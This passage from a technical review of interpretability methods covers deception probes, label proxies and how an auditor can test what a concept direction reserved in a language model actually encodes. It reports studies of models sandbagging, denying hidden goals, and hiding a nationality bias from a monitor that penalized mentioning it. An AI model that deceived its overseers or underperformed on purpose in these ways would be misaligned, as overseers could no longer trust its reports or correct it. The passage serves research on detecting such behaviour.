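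The role-play probe and the instruction probe both raised false alarms on 87–100% of examples in four groups: sarcastic remarks, counterfactuals, wrong answers in a game that required them, and lines recited by an actor in rehearsal. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe raised an alarm 96% of the time and the instruction probe only 4%. The training data for both probes used the label "deceptive", but the probes had learned different rules.

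Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, to false statements or to any text related to deception. Their own results count against the third explanation, because the false-alarm rate stayed below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie, even though the resulting text was plainly about deception. The rate was also below 36% when the model played a visiting alien, but in their published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of those answers may not have been false. They tested only two probes on one model and warn against generalizing further.

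Labels in evaluation sets can have a similar fault. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a test whose makers reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that would make the answer deceptive. One prompt asks the model to show tax auditors a certificate for a charitable donation. The judge has the information that the donor never gave the money, but the model does not, so presenting the certificate would not be a lie.

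The instructions used to produce a probe's training data matter more than most other decisions in building the probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B. In each training pair, the model gave the same factual statement under an honest and a deceptive instruction, and they cut the statement off before it became clear whether it was true. They varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. The gap is large, although these shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the main experiment tried only three layers.

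The standard instructions told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The resulting probe scored 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure, below the 0.5 expected from chance, which means it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Instructions about concealment raised the score for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests, from 0.518 to 0.657. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best instructions for each set after seeing the results, so these gains are somewhat overstated. But probes trained directly on each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information separating lies from honest answers that training with the general label had not picked out.

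*Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes only on "contextual" falsehoods and tested them on introspective ones, such as a model denying a hidden goal. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models that researchers had given a hidden goal, but only 0.63 on one that was sandbagging in mathematics. For falsehoods caused by political censorship, they scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Because the probes succeeded in such different settings, they probably did not rely on the style of one dataset. They could still have detected some other property that accompanies falsehoods in every setting, and a recited line or a sarcastic remark would be a better test for that.

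Other researchers still consider the problem open. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes that deception probes appear to learn spurious correlations, and looks for a subset of dimensions that generalizes from role-played lies to insider trading and sandbagging. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that models tell on instruction with lies they tell unprompted, and finds that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it. A location reserved for a concept could therefore work for monitoring but be the wrong place to intervene.

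### From reading a concept to placing one

Probes only read a finished model, so their failures are indirect evidence about reserved locations, and some of that evidence applies to them better than the rest.

The labels are equally ambiguous whether a developer uses the average activation of the harmful examples to read a model or to train one, because any style those examples all share stays in the average. Wang and colleagues' results also add to the concern about anchoring early. Their first-layer probes, which read activations before the model had done much processing, were already 94–98% accurate on familiar data, so wording alone could probably satisfy an anchor at the start of training.

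The failure rates apply much less well to anchoring. Wang and colleagues' classifier could use any pattern in thousands of dimensions that separated two small datasets. In anchoring, the activations must also help the model predict text. Unlabelled requests for bread recipes would appear throughout training, and a repulsive term could push them away from the reserved direction. The classifier labelled three quarters of bread requests harmful, but that alone is no reason to expect the same error rate from a direction reserved for harmfulness.

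Training can also create problems that a probe cannot. Harmfulness and refusal are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, but that model was trained without an anchor. If the company applied its anchor to every token of each labelled request, including the formatting before the reply, it would pull both concepts towards the same direction and might merge them. *HARC* (2026) shows that training can change how the two are related. It confirms that their directions are separable, then fine-tunes models to couple them on purpose so that jailbreaks have more difficulty suppressing refusal. A company that coupled them by accident would lose both when it ablated the location.

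### Units trained to carry a label

Some systems fall between probes and reserved locations, because they train a particular unit to match a label. Some of these use *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rebuild a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers normally train sparse autoencoders without labels and work out afterwards what each unit responds to. In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) chose one unit in advance and added a loss that tied it to toxicity labels. Turning that unit up or down changes how toxic the language model's output is.

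SCAR keeps the language model frozen, so its toxicity unit is closer to a probe than to an anchored direction. Training can rearrange the autoencoder's units around the label, but it cannot change how the language model represents toxicity. A success with SCAR is therefore weak evidence that the same labels would work during pretraining.

Härle and colleagues used Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, for both their labels and most of their evaluation. This makes a proxy hard to detect. If the service gave high scores to swearing and low scores to politely worded abuse, the unit would learn to do the same and still do well in the evaluation. They did not test for this, for example with friendly messages full of swear words.

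Later versions cover more concepts. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025) ties units to labels for toxicity, writing style and private attributes, and reports better detection and finer steering with less damage to text quality. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* places toxicity and style in the same autoencoder. This is a step towards separating deception from hostility, since a likely proxy with its own unit can be represented there instead of in the unit for the intended concept. The harder question of how well the separation holds for closely related concepts was left for future work.

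Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with a direction for each concept, comes much closer to having a reserved location because the labels shape the language model throughout its training. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, each chunk of training text has a list of concepts such as "legal", "politeness" or "apology". A narrow layer near the output rebuilds the model's activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, and the model predicts the next token from only this rebuilt version.

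The labels are positive only, so a chunk without the label "apology" counts as unknown, not as free of apologies. This is sensible when annotations are incomplete, but if an annotator marked formal apologies more often than casual ones, the labels would still fit "formal apology" better than "apology". Each label also covers a whole chunk, including any complaint that the apology answers.

Madsen and colleagues scaled their models over a thousandfold range of training computation and tracked four measures: errors in detecting concepts, entanglement between concepts, the share of each prediction that passes through concepts, and how well the concept directions match their human labels. All four improved with scale. These results are encouraging for coverage and exclusivity, but they are weaker evidence about proxies. If the same kind of annotation supplies the right answers, the detection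 score counts the annotator's mistakes as correct. Low entanglement between the named concepts also does not rule out a proxy that has no name in the library.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* also used a language model to score the quality of individual concepts from 0 to 10, based on each concept's label and the tokens it promotes most strongly. This method would probably catch a concept labeled "apology" that promotes words about football, but it would be less likely to catch one that promotes "sorry", "regret" and "inconvenience" while responding to customer-service emails in general.

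Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) goes further by intervening on the model. It identifies the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, and suppresses them while the model runs. This changes the output, which is good evidence that the model uses the directions for those concepts. But if the direction labelled "explosives" represented practical chemistry in general, suppressing it would also stop the instructions. The difference would show only in how the altered model answered harmless chemistry questions.

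## How can an auditor find out what landed at the reserved location?

One check is to hold back some of the labelled messages, train the model on the rest, and see whether the reserved location picks out the held-back messages. This check can favour the proxy if the same labeller marked both sets.

Researchers usually report such a check as an *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the 0.5-to-1 score used for the deception probes, which measures how often a positive example outscores a negative one (a tie counts as half). For a detector that only answers yes or no, it works out as

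AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of positives flagged − share of negatives flagged)

In the earlier comparison of two labellers, A noticed hostile lies far more readily than friendly ones and also marked some angry but true statements as lies. The table shows how two idealized detectors score on those passages, first against A's labels and then against the truth.

| Detector | Flags among A's labelled passages | Flags among the unlabelled | AUROC on A's labels | AUROC on the truth |
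|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure hostility | 98.0% | 4.7% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Pure deception | 80.4% | 0.9% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

An auditor who relied on A's labels would prefer the hostility detector and mark down the perfect deception detector for disagreeing with A. More labels from A would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. With labels from B, who made the same number of mistakes but at random, the auditor would rank the two correctly, scoring the deception detector 0.90 and the hostility detector 0.80.

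Correct labels fix this ranking, but a score can still mix in a proxy and have a perfect AUROC, as Klein (2026) points out in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Suppose the location's score adds 1 if a message is deceptive and 0.5 if it is hostile. Every lie then scores at least 1 and every truth at most 0.5, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for a pure deception score. An auditor can detect the difference only by changing a message's hostility and nothing else.

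A probe trained on a proxy can score well above chance on ordinary test data. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this with an image classifier in *Probing the Probes*. They trained a probe to detect a concept, such as horses, and collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe with those mistakes as its only "horse" examples. Across 148 concepts, the second probes were 74% accurate at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, whereas the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

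### Rival concepts, and examples that separate them

An auditor should first list what else could fit the labels, before anyone has seen the location's scores. Some alternatives come from how the company made its labels, such as the words on a filter list or the layout of an archive. Others are related concepts, which for deception include role-play, sarcasm, honest error and "seems deceptive to the labeller". The list should also divide the concept into kinds, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* does by testing fabrication and omission separately, because a location that misses one kind can look as if it holds a proxy. The list alone can't detect a proxy, and most of the later steps can miss an alternative that isn't on it.

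For each rival concept, the auditor then needs both sorts of example in which it and the intended concept disagree, labelled by someone who knows more than the original labeller did. In the population that A and B labelled, 1,000 random passages would contain about 40 angry truths but only 2 friendly lies, so finding 60 friendly lies by random sampling would mean checking about 30,000 passages. It takes less work to look for them where the facts are known, as in settled fraud cases, or to pay people to write them.

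Written examples can introduce another correlated proxy. If staff write all the friendly lies and customers wrote everything else, "written by staff" will separate those lies from the other messages as well as deception does. Staff should therefore also write honest messages on the same subjects and of the same length.

The number of examples an auditor needs depends on how small a miss rate they want to rule out. If the location misses a share p of friendly lies, it catches all of n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result.

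| Friendly lies tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single miss among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%. The examples also have to be independent. If the 60 lies are variations on six templates, they may give little more information than six examples, and the bound for six with no misses is 39%. Testing many rivals also requires more examples. For ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs about 104 examples instead of 60.

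False alarms on ordinary honest messages need a stricter limit. The population contains 95,000 friendly truths, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 4,750 false alarms, compared with 1,000 lies in total. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 friendly truths and get no alarms. These are easy to collect because most messages are friendly truths. The auditor should set the alarm level beforehand, using other examples, so that no one can pick the level that makes the results look best.

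### The response in all four cells

The auditor next runs the examples through the model and records the location's score for each combination of concept and rival. The auditor can then distinguish the main failures by the pattern of scores.

| What the location holds | Hostile lie | Friendly lie | Angry truth | Friendly truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | High | High | Low | Low |
| Hostility | High | Low | High | Low |
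| Only hostile lies (low coverage) | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Deception and hostility (low exclusivity) | High | High | High | Low |

Klein calls the AUROC on the two middle columns, where concept and proxy disagree, "conflict" and warns against treating it as a complete test. A detector that responds only to friendliness would pass perfectly, because it would rank every friendly lie above every angry truth. Klein therefore also measures how well the score predicts the rival among lies alone and among truths alone, where a pure deception score would do no better than chance.

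These measures can also help a company choose among candidates. Klein trained many probes on data in which the target and a rival agreed 90% of the time, then chose among them by conflict score instead of AUROC. Wherever the probe chosen by AUROC depended noticeably on the rival, the one chosen by conflict score depended on it less, and its AUROC was lower by at most 0.012 on average. This method requires labels for the rival on the examples used for choosing, but no specially edited texts.

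The auditor should use the same direction and scale in every cell. Fitting a new probe for each condition instead tests whether some direction separates the examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction across conditions and reporting it next to any refitted probes. The paper also describes a test in which the concept stays constant. Its probes had learned to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. When given activations from inserted replies that stated nothing true or false, they still separated the two instructions, although no reply was a lie.

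With several rivals, the table becomes a grid. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports such a grid for two small language models, with every probe tested on every concept. The probes were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on unrelated ones, which an auditor would hope to see at a reserved location. The auditor should also record strongly negative scores as well as alarms, because cyan went unnoticed at the negative end of the red axis in the colour experiments.

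This step detects proxies on the list and gaps in coverage. It can give misleading results when the cells also differ in some other way. For example, if the friendly lies are longer than the angry truths, a location that responds to length will seem to match the intended concept more closely than it does.

### Changing one feature at a time

Matched pairs deal with this by keeping everything else in a message the same. The auditor changes a message's tone without changing its claims and measures how far the score moves. Klein divides the average movement by the average gap between examples with the concept and examples without it. A result of 0 means the rival has no effect on average, and 1 means changing the rival moves the score as much as changing the concept. In the simplified model of the two labellers, the result for tone would be about 1.2 on the direction from A's labels and 0.75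 on the direction from B's.

Klein's results show why this step is worthwhile. In one test, probes on Qwen2.5-7B scored a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, and people rewrote only the part of the review about the food. Nine probes were statistically equivalent in AUROC, yet rewriting the food part moved their service scores by amounts ranging from 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between good and bad service. Checking that the scores responded to service did not expose the problem either, because all the most accurate probes responded about as much as they should when the service changed, regardless of how they responded when the food changed.

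The training data mattered more than any natural link between the two properties. In ordinary product reviews, the use of "I" or "my" is unrelated to whether the reviewer is pleased. But when Klein selected training reviews in which the two went together, the probes relied on the first person at least as much as on negation, which does accompany bad reviews in ordinary data. An auditor should therefore check the company's labelled set for other properties that correlate with the labels, including ones that nobody would associate with lying.

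Two precautions make the measurement more reliable. One is to record the average size of the score's movements as well as their average direction, because large movements in opposite directions cancel out when direction is counted. The other is to make *placebo edits*, such as replacing neutral words with synonyms, to see how much the score moves when nothing relevant has changed. In Klein's tests, placebo edits moved the score by a median of 1–6% of the gap.

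The edits may be faulty. Two language models checked each of Klein's edits, and both accepted 93% of the gender edits in short biographies but only 58% of the negation edits. In further checks, language models flagged 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as having altered the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as having broken the text. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" makes a review harsher, so a change in score may be correct.

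Editing a message to change only its truthfulness is even harder, because any new claim requires new words. One solution is to leave the message alone and change the facts. "I posted the cheque on Monday" is honest if records earlier in the conversation show a cheque posted on Monday, and a lie if the writer knows there was none. The records still differ between the two versions, so they may need a control of their own.

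### Removing the location, or swapping its contents

A location can respond to deception without the model using it to deceive. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds, in three model families, that the easiest direction to read a concept from is not the most effective one for changing the model's behaviour. The fifth step is therefore to suppress or ablate the location and compare the model's performance before and after. If the location holds deception, the model should get worse at producing or predicting friendly lies and stay about as good at angry truths.

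The comparison should include neighbouring subjects, which for deception might be fiction with a villain, poker commentary, and questions about a character's mistaken beliefs. Each subject needs its own score, because an average over several is hard to interpret, as with the 38% penalty on medicine and related subjects after biology was removed. If the company plans to use both suppression and ablation, the auditor should try both, because they can damage different content.

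A drop in accuracy after a direction is removed does not by itself prove that the model was using the intended concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested this with classifiers that could not have been using the concept. They trained one to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, using only examples with the same value for negation so that words such as "never" could not help. They then repeatedly fitted a probe for negation and removed its direction from the activations. Wherever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, because the probes' directions also contained features the classifier used.

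A reserved location requires only one removal, so the slow collapse over dozens of removals is unlikely, but the underlying error can still occur the first time. If the reserved direction mixes deception with hostility, suppressing it will harm tasks that depend on tone, and an auditor who looks only at the total damage may count this as success. Kumar and colleagues recommend a check that also applies here, which is that removing a concept should not change a classifier that never used it.

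An *interchange intervention* is more precise than removal. The auditor runs the model on two messages and replaces the location's value in one run with its value from the other. For a reserved direction v of length one, an activation z and an activation z* from the second message, the new activation is

z′ = z + ((z* − z)·v)v

The operation leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If the value comes from a run in which the model lied, the direction probably carries deception if the model now lies in the same friendly tone as before, or hostility if it now gives a true answer rudely. Many researchers call this operation activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

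*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this test. A language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" while the experimenter replaces one feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature holds the continent, the answer should change to Asia. When the prompt is about which language people speak in Paris, the same replacement should leave the answer as French. The benchmark score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often other attributes stay the same.

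Each score averages two rates, how often an intervention changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes alone. On Llama 2 7B, features found with a probe scored 49% on cities and other entities the method had not seen. The best method, which was trained to do both at once, scored 60%. An intervention that changed nothing would score about 50% by leaving every other attribute alone, so an auditor should report the two rates separately.

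Huang and colleagues also found pairs of attributes that none of their supervised methods could separate well, such as country and language, or latitude and longitude, although continent and language did separate. If deception and hostility turned out to be such a pair in a company's model, better labels for the audit would not separate them, and the company would have to accept that suppressing one changes the other.

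*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how interchange interventions can also produce an effect that the model never produces by itself. Suppose one direction varies with hostility but no later layer uses it, while another hardly ever varies but would make the model lie if activations shifted along it. Swapping activations between inputs along a direction halfway between the two turns part of the difference in hostility into a shift along the second direction, which makes the model lie, so the test appears to have found deception.

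This happens most easily when someone searches for the direction with the largest effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that a direction trained this way can have a larger effect than replacing the model's entire activation. Developers choose a reserved direction before training, so it isn't selected for its effect. The problem returns if the auditor searches inside a larger reserved subspace for the part that works best. In either case, the auditor can compare the effect with that of replacing the whole activation, and should be suspicious if it is larger.

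### Looking for the concept elsewhere

The sixth step checks what the reserved location leaves out, whereas the earlier tests mostly check what it contains. This step matters most before a company publishes a model and claims to have removed something from it.

An auditor can train new decoders on the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues did this with a network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder, which they call a *certificate*, to rebuild all ten digits from one half alone, without changing the compressed code. The certificate trained on the last 16 numbers rebuilt 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

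This was a demanding test because, as Cloud and colleagues note, a code learned from only half of the digits normally contains enough information to rebuild the other half. If a certificate fails, that is therefore good evidence that the information is gone, at least in a form that kind of decoder can use. A more powerful decoder might still recover it, so the auditor should try several.

For deception, the auditor would ablate the location, freeze what remains and train a decoder to tell lies from honest messages. If the decoder succeeds, deception may have survived, but one other possible explanation is that the decoder is using the proxy, hostile tone. If tone and truthfulness agree in 80% of the decoder's examples, a decoder that detects only hostility will be 80% accurate even if no trace of deception remains. Making the four combinations of tone and truthfulness equally common removes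 this advantage. This balancing is also necessary because a probe may use a correlated feature even when the concept alone would give perfect accuracy, as Kumar and colleagues proved for a simplified case. The extra feature widens the gap between the two classes by helping with borderline examples.

The other explanation is that the decoder has memorized its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. They also assigned each word a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Since the tags had no linguistic meaning, a probe could learn them only by memorizing which word had which tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

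| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was as accurate as the linear one but could have learned almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks always measure memorization by the probe, since the language model's own activations may also help it fit random tags. The probe introduced in that paper reached 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

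High selectivity does not rule out a proxy either. A decoder that detects hostility would be highly selective for "deception", because it would do well on A's labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

A more useful control shuffles the labels only among examples that match on the suspected proxy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help it when inserted into a run where it answers directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position alone. The experimenters therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position and trained control probes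 on the result. All 50 probes trained on the true labels did better than these controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. A company could similarly shuffle its "deceptive" labels among the hostile messages, and separately among the friendly ones. A decoder trained on the shuffled labels could still use hostility, so any advantage of the original decoder must come from something other than hostility.

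The auditor can also test behaviour through *relearning*, which means retraining the ablated model on a few examples and measuring how much of the ability returns. When Cloud and colleagues retrained their story models on 64 stories about trees, they undid most of the effect of a popular removal method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted text. Before retraining, that method had looked the most effective. The result needs to be compared with a model that never saw the unwanted text, because that model would also learn something from 64 stories. Such a model is unlikely to exist for deception, because lies appear throughout ordinary text.

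Decoders and relearning tests both detect low coverage. Neither can show that nothing remains, because an attacker may have more examples or a better method. Fraser and Wielopolski also cite earlier evidence that networks can compensate for a deleted part.

### Placebos and repeated runs

The last step is to repeat the audit on locations that should fail it, because almost any location would pass some tests. For example, the direction for vampires and werewolves removed reward hacking just as well as the real reward-hacking direction did.

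A common baseline is a random direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task as either a test or real use, and compared its scores with those from a random direction of the same length. Random directions are easy to beat in a large model, because in 4,000 dimensions one typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given concept. Stronger baselines include directions for real but irrelevant concepts, and directions from a small model that the company trains with the same number of labels on randomly chosen texts. If the reserved location is compared with 19 of these stronger baselines and is really no better than they are, it has a one in 20 chance of ranking first.

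An audit of one model applies only to that model, so repeated training runs are needed to test whether the method is reliable. The next run may come out differently, especially under ablation, where results in the colour experiments varied a good deal. Even five successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation as for missed lies.

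Agreement between runs also cannot rule out a proxy. If every run uses A's labels, every run can learn hostility.

### Rivals that nobody listed

These tests can rule out only the rival concepts that someone thought to test. Klein accepts this limit, describing such tests as necessary but not sufficient to show that a score measures what its name implies. An auditor can still improve the chances of finding a rival that no one listed.

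An auditor can examine which messages the location responds to. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers look closely at directions an algorithm finds without labels, but rarely question a direction trained for a named concept, because they expect to see that concept in it. A company could show people messages from across the whole range of scores, without telling them what the location is for, and ask what the high-scoring ones have in common. If several readers answer "complaints", the company can add that to its list of rival concepts.

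Another way is to search the activations without naming concepts first. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, group an image network's activations by direction and use the network's own weights to favour directions that affect its predictions. They argue that such a search can also reveal counterintuitive concepts that a person would not have guessed. An auditor could compare the reserved direction with each direction the search finds. But the method has been tried on image networks, and someone would still have to work out what each direction meant.

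Testing on new sources helps an auditor tell the intended concept from a correlated proxy, even if no one has identified the proxy. A layout or turn of phrase that accompanies lies in one archive is unlikely to do so in ten unrelated ones. The sample size is then the number of sources, however many messages each contains. Succeeding on all ten is compatible with failing on up to 26% of similar sources.

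### When nobody knows the right answer

The procedure requires someone who can tell which examples have the concept. An expert can usually do this for hazardous biology, and the person who wrote the message can do it for fraud. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet tell with enough confidence which examples show *strategic deception* by an AI, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

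Deception is hard to label because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Seeing whether it stops when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to decide. Their AI examples are just as hard to label. Training rewarded one model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which could be concealment or a habit. In another test, a user claimed to need the right answer to a biology question in order to build a weapon. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, but this hardly counts as deception because it then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the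 plan.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to use the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which gives a clear label when a model writes that it intends to mislead. But deception that the model does not write about then counts as honest, so "deception the model mentions in its reasoning" becomes a proxy that fits every label. Another is to train a model on invented documents until it holds a known belief, then test whether it lies about that belief. The belief sometimes fails to take hold, especially if it is implausible, and checking whether it did requires the same uncertain questioning as before. Models that act as agents offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their words, but there are usually more innocent explanations to rule out. A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but nobody could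 confirm this without examples of strategic lies.

The most developed reply is to audit for a narrower concept. *Telling FIBS* labels whether a model knowingly states a falsehood, regardless of its intentions. The dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, including games of deception, instructions to lie and disreputable characters, so a single layout or topic is unlikely to accompany all the falsehoods. But the paper estimated its rate of labelling errors by comparing the labels with the judgements of another AI model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate could miss mistakes that the labels and that model share. Smith and colleagues add that role-play and changed beliefs make knowing falsehood hard to label too. Passing the audit would justify calling a location "knowing falsehood" in settings like these, but that concept excludes misleading silences and true statements chosen to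 deceive.

The objection affects some steps much less than others. To test whether tone changes the score, the auditor needs to know only that the edit left the message's claims and context unchanged, not whether the original message was a lie. The same is true of tests for length, layout, topic and role-play. An auditor who could not label any cases of strategic deception could therefore still show that a location responds to hostility, and reject it. To approve a location for strategic deception, the auditor would also need known cases of strategic deception to test it on.

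## Which labels and training changes favour the intended concept?

Suppose an audit shows that the location trained on labeller A's labels responds to hostility, and the company can afford 40 more labels. Using them on friendly lies will usually help most, because A's 102 labels cover 80 hostile lies, 20 angry truths and only two friendly lies.

If the company replaces 40 of A's labels, chosen at random, with 40 checked friendly lies, the new set contains on average 48.6 hostile lies, 41.2 friendly lies and 12.2 angry truths. Deception rises from 1% of all messages to 88.1% of the labelled messages, a difference of 0.87. Hostility rises from 4.8% to 59.6%, a difference of 0.55. Deception now rises more than hostility, whereas hostility rose more before the change.

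| Labelled set | Rise in deception | Rise in hostility | Angle from deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 102 labels | 0.79 | 0.93 | 50° |
| 1,020 labels from A | 0.79 | 0.93 | 50° |
| A's 102 labels plus 40 friendly lies | 0.85 | 0.66 | 38° |
| 62 of A's labels plus 40 friendly lies | 0.87 | 0.55 | 32° |
| The same, after discarding A's 20 mistakes and 20 hostile lies | 0.99 | 0.54 | 29° |

The angles come from the same simplified model as before, in which deception and hostility shift an activation equally far in perpendicular directions. They also depend on the new labels being correct and the new messages sharing no other unusual feature. If hostility shifted activations twice as far as deception, the replacement would reduce the angle from 67° to 52°, which is still closer to hostility than to deception. If a quarter of the new "lies" were really friendly truths, the angle would be 35°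 instead of 32°. If staff had written all 40 in a recognizable style used nowhere else, that style would become a second proxy and the angle would be 38°.

More labels from A do not help, because they contain the same mixture. They reduce the chance error in the average, so the location gets closer to the wrong direction. To get 40 friendly lies from A, the company would need about 2,040 labels, which would also include 1,600 hostile lies and 400 angry truths.

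Experiments on images also support using dissociating examples. For example, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that as the training data included more of them, classifiers improved in *worst-group accuracy*, which is their accuracy on the combination of label and proxy that they handled worst.

Forty labels may still be too few to remove deception. Suppressing a direction 32° from deception leaves about half the original distance between friendly lies and friendly truths, compared with about three quarters at 50°. Eliminating the tilt would require hostility to be as rare among the labelled messages as it is overall, so about 97 of 102 labelled messages would have to be friendly lies. The resulting direction might then miss hostile lies if the model represents them differently.

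### Pairs that differ only in the concept

A matched pair consists of a lie and an honest message with the same tone, subject and length. Subtracting the honest message's activation from the lie's cancels whatever the two messages share, so the average difference can point towards deception even if every message is hostile. The company doesn't need to know which proxy it is cancelling, as long as both messages in each pair share it.

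The ordinary anchor loss cannot use the comparison, because it only attracts labelled lies. A repulsive term on the honest message could supply the missing half:

(1 − ẑ_lie·v) + ẑ_truth·v = 1 − (ẑ_lie − ẑ_truth)·v

Fraser and Wielopolski use a similar repulsive term, but they applied it to every colour and did not test it on matched pairs.

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment. The researchers made 128 pairs of eye scans by pasting signs of disease onto one healthy scan and healthy patches onto the other, so both scans in a pair were edited. They used the pairs to find directions for the disease signs in a network, then added a regularizer that drew activations towards those directions while the network learned to diagnose diabetic eye disease. The training scans also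 carried a visible marker that correlated with the diagnosis, and the researchers reversed this correlation in the test.

The regularizer substantially improved accuracy on the reversed test, but only with settings taken from an earlier artificial task. When Corbetta and colleagues chose the settings using data with the original correlation, accuracy improved little, because networks that relied on the marker scored well on that data. A company that used A's labels to choose the penalty weight λ could make the same mistake. The regularizer also had minimal effect in the larger ResNet152 network.

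*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways to correct image classifiers when data were scarce and the proxy was very strong. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* was the most consistently effective. In this method, a program makes small changes to an image until the classifier's answer changes, and such images are added to the training data. This produces near-matched pairs without requiring labels for the proxy. To do the same for deception, a program would have to change whether a message is truthful without changing its style, which is much harder than editing a picture.

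### Other labellers, and fewer doubtful labels

A second labeller with a different bias may help less than a company expects. If half of the 102 labels came from A and half from B, whose mistakes are random, the angle would fall from 50° to 44°, while B's labels alone would give 37°. To do better, the company needs a labeller who notices friendly lies more readily than hostile ones, but that labeller may introduce another proxy, such as flattery.

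A training method could also use the disagreement between labellers. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) discusses *invariant risk minimization*, which favours features that support the same classifier across several datasets, called environments. If each labeller's work formed one environment, hostility would predict A's labels better than B's, which would count against using it as a feature. Nobody would have to identify hostility as the proxy, but the labellers would have to differ in how much they rely on it. Treating labellers as environments is an extrapolation that the paper does not test. AI labellers from different companies may differ too little for this to work, since leading models share many of their errors.

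The company could instead leave doubtful messages unlabelled. With anchoring, this removes a pull that may be wrong. With Selective Gradient Masking, it puts the message in the unlabelled pool. The colour experiments suggest that random gaps in labelling do little harm, since anchoring worked even though pure red was unlabelled most of the times it appeared. But a person's doubts usually follow a pattern, so the gaps they leave usually wouldn't be random.

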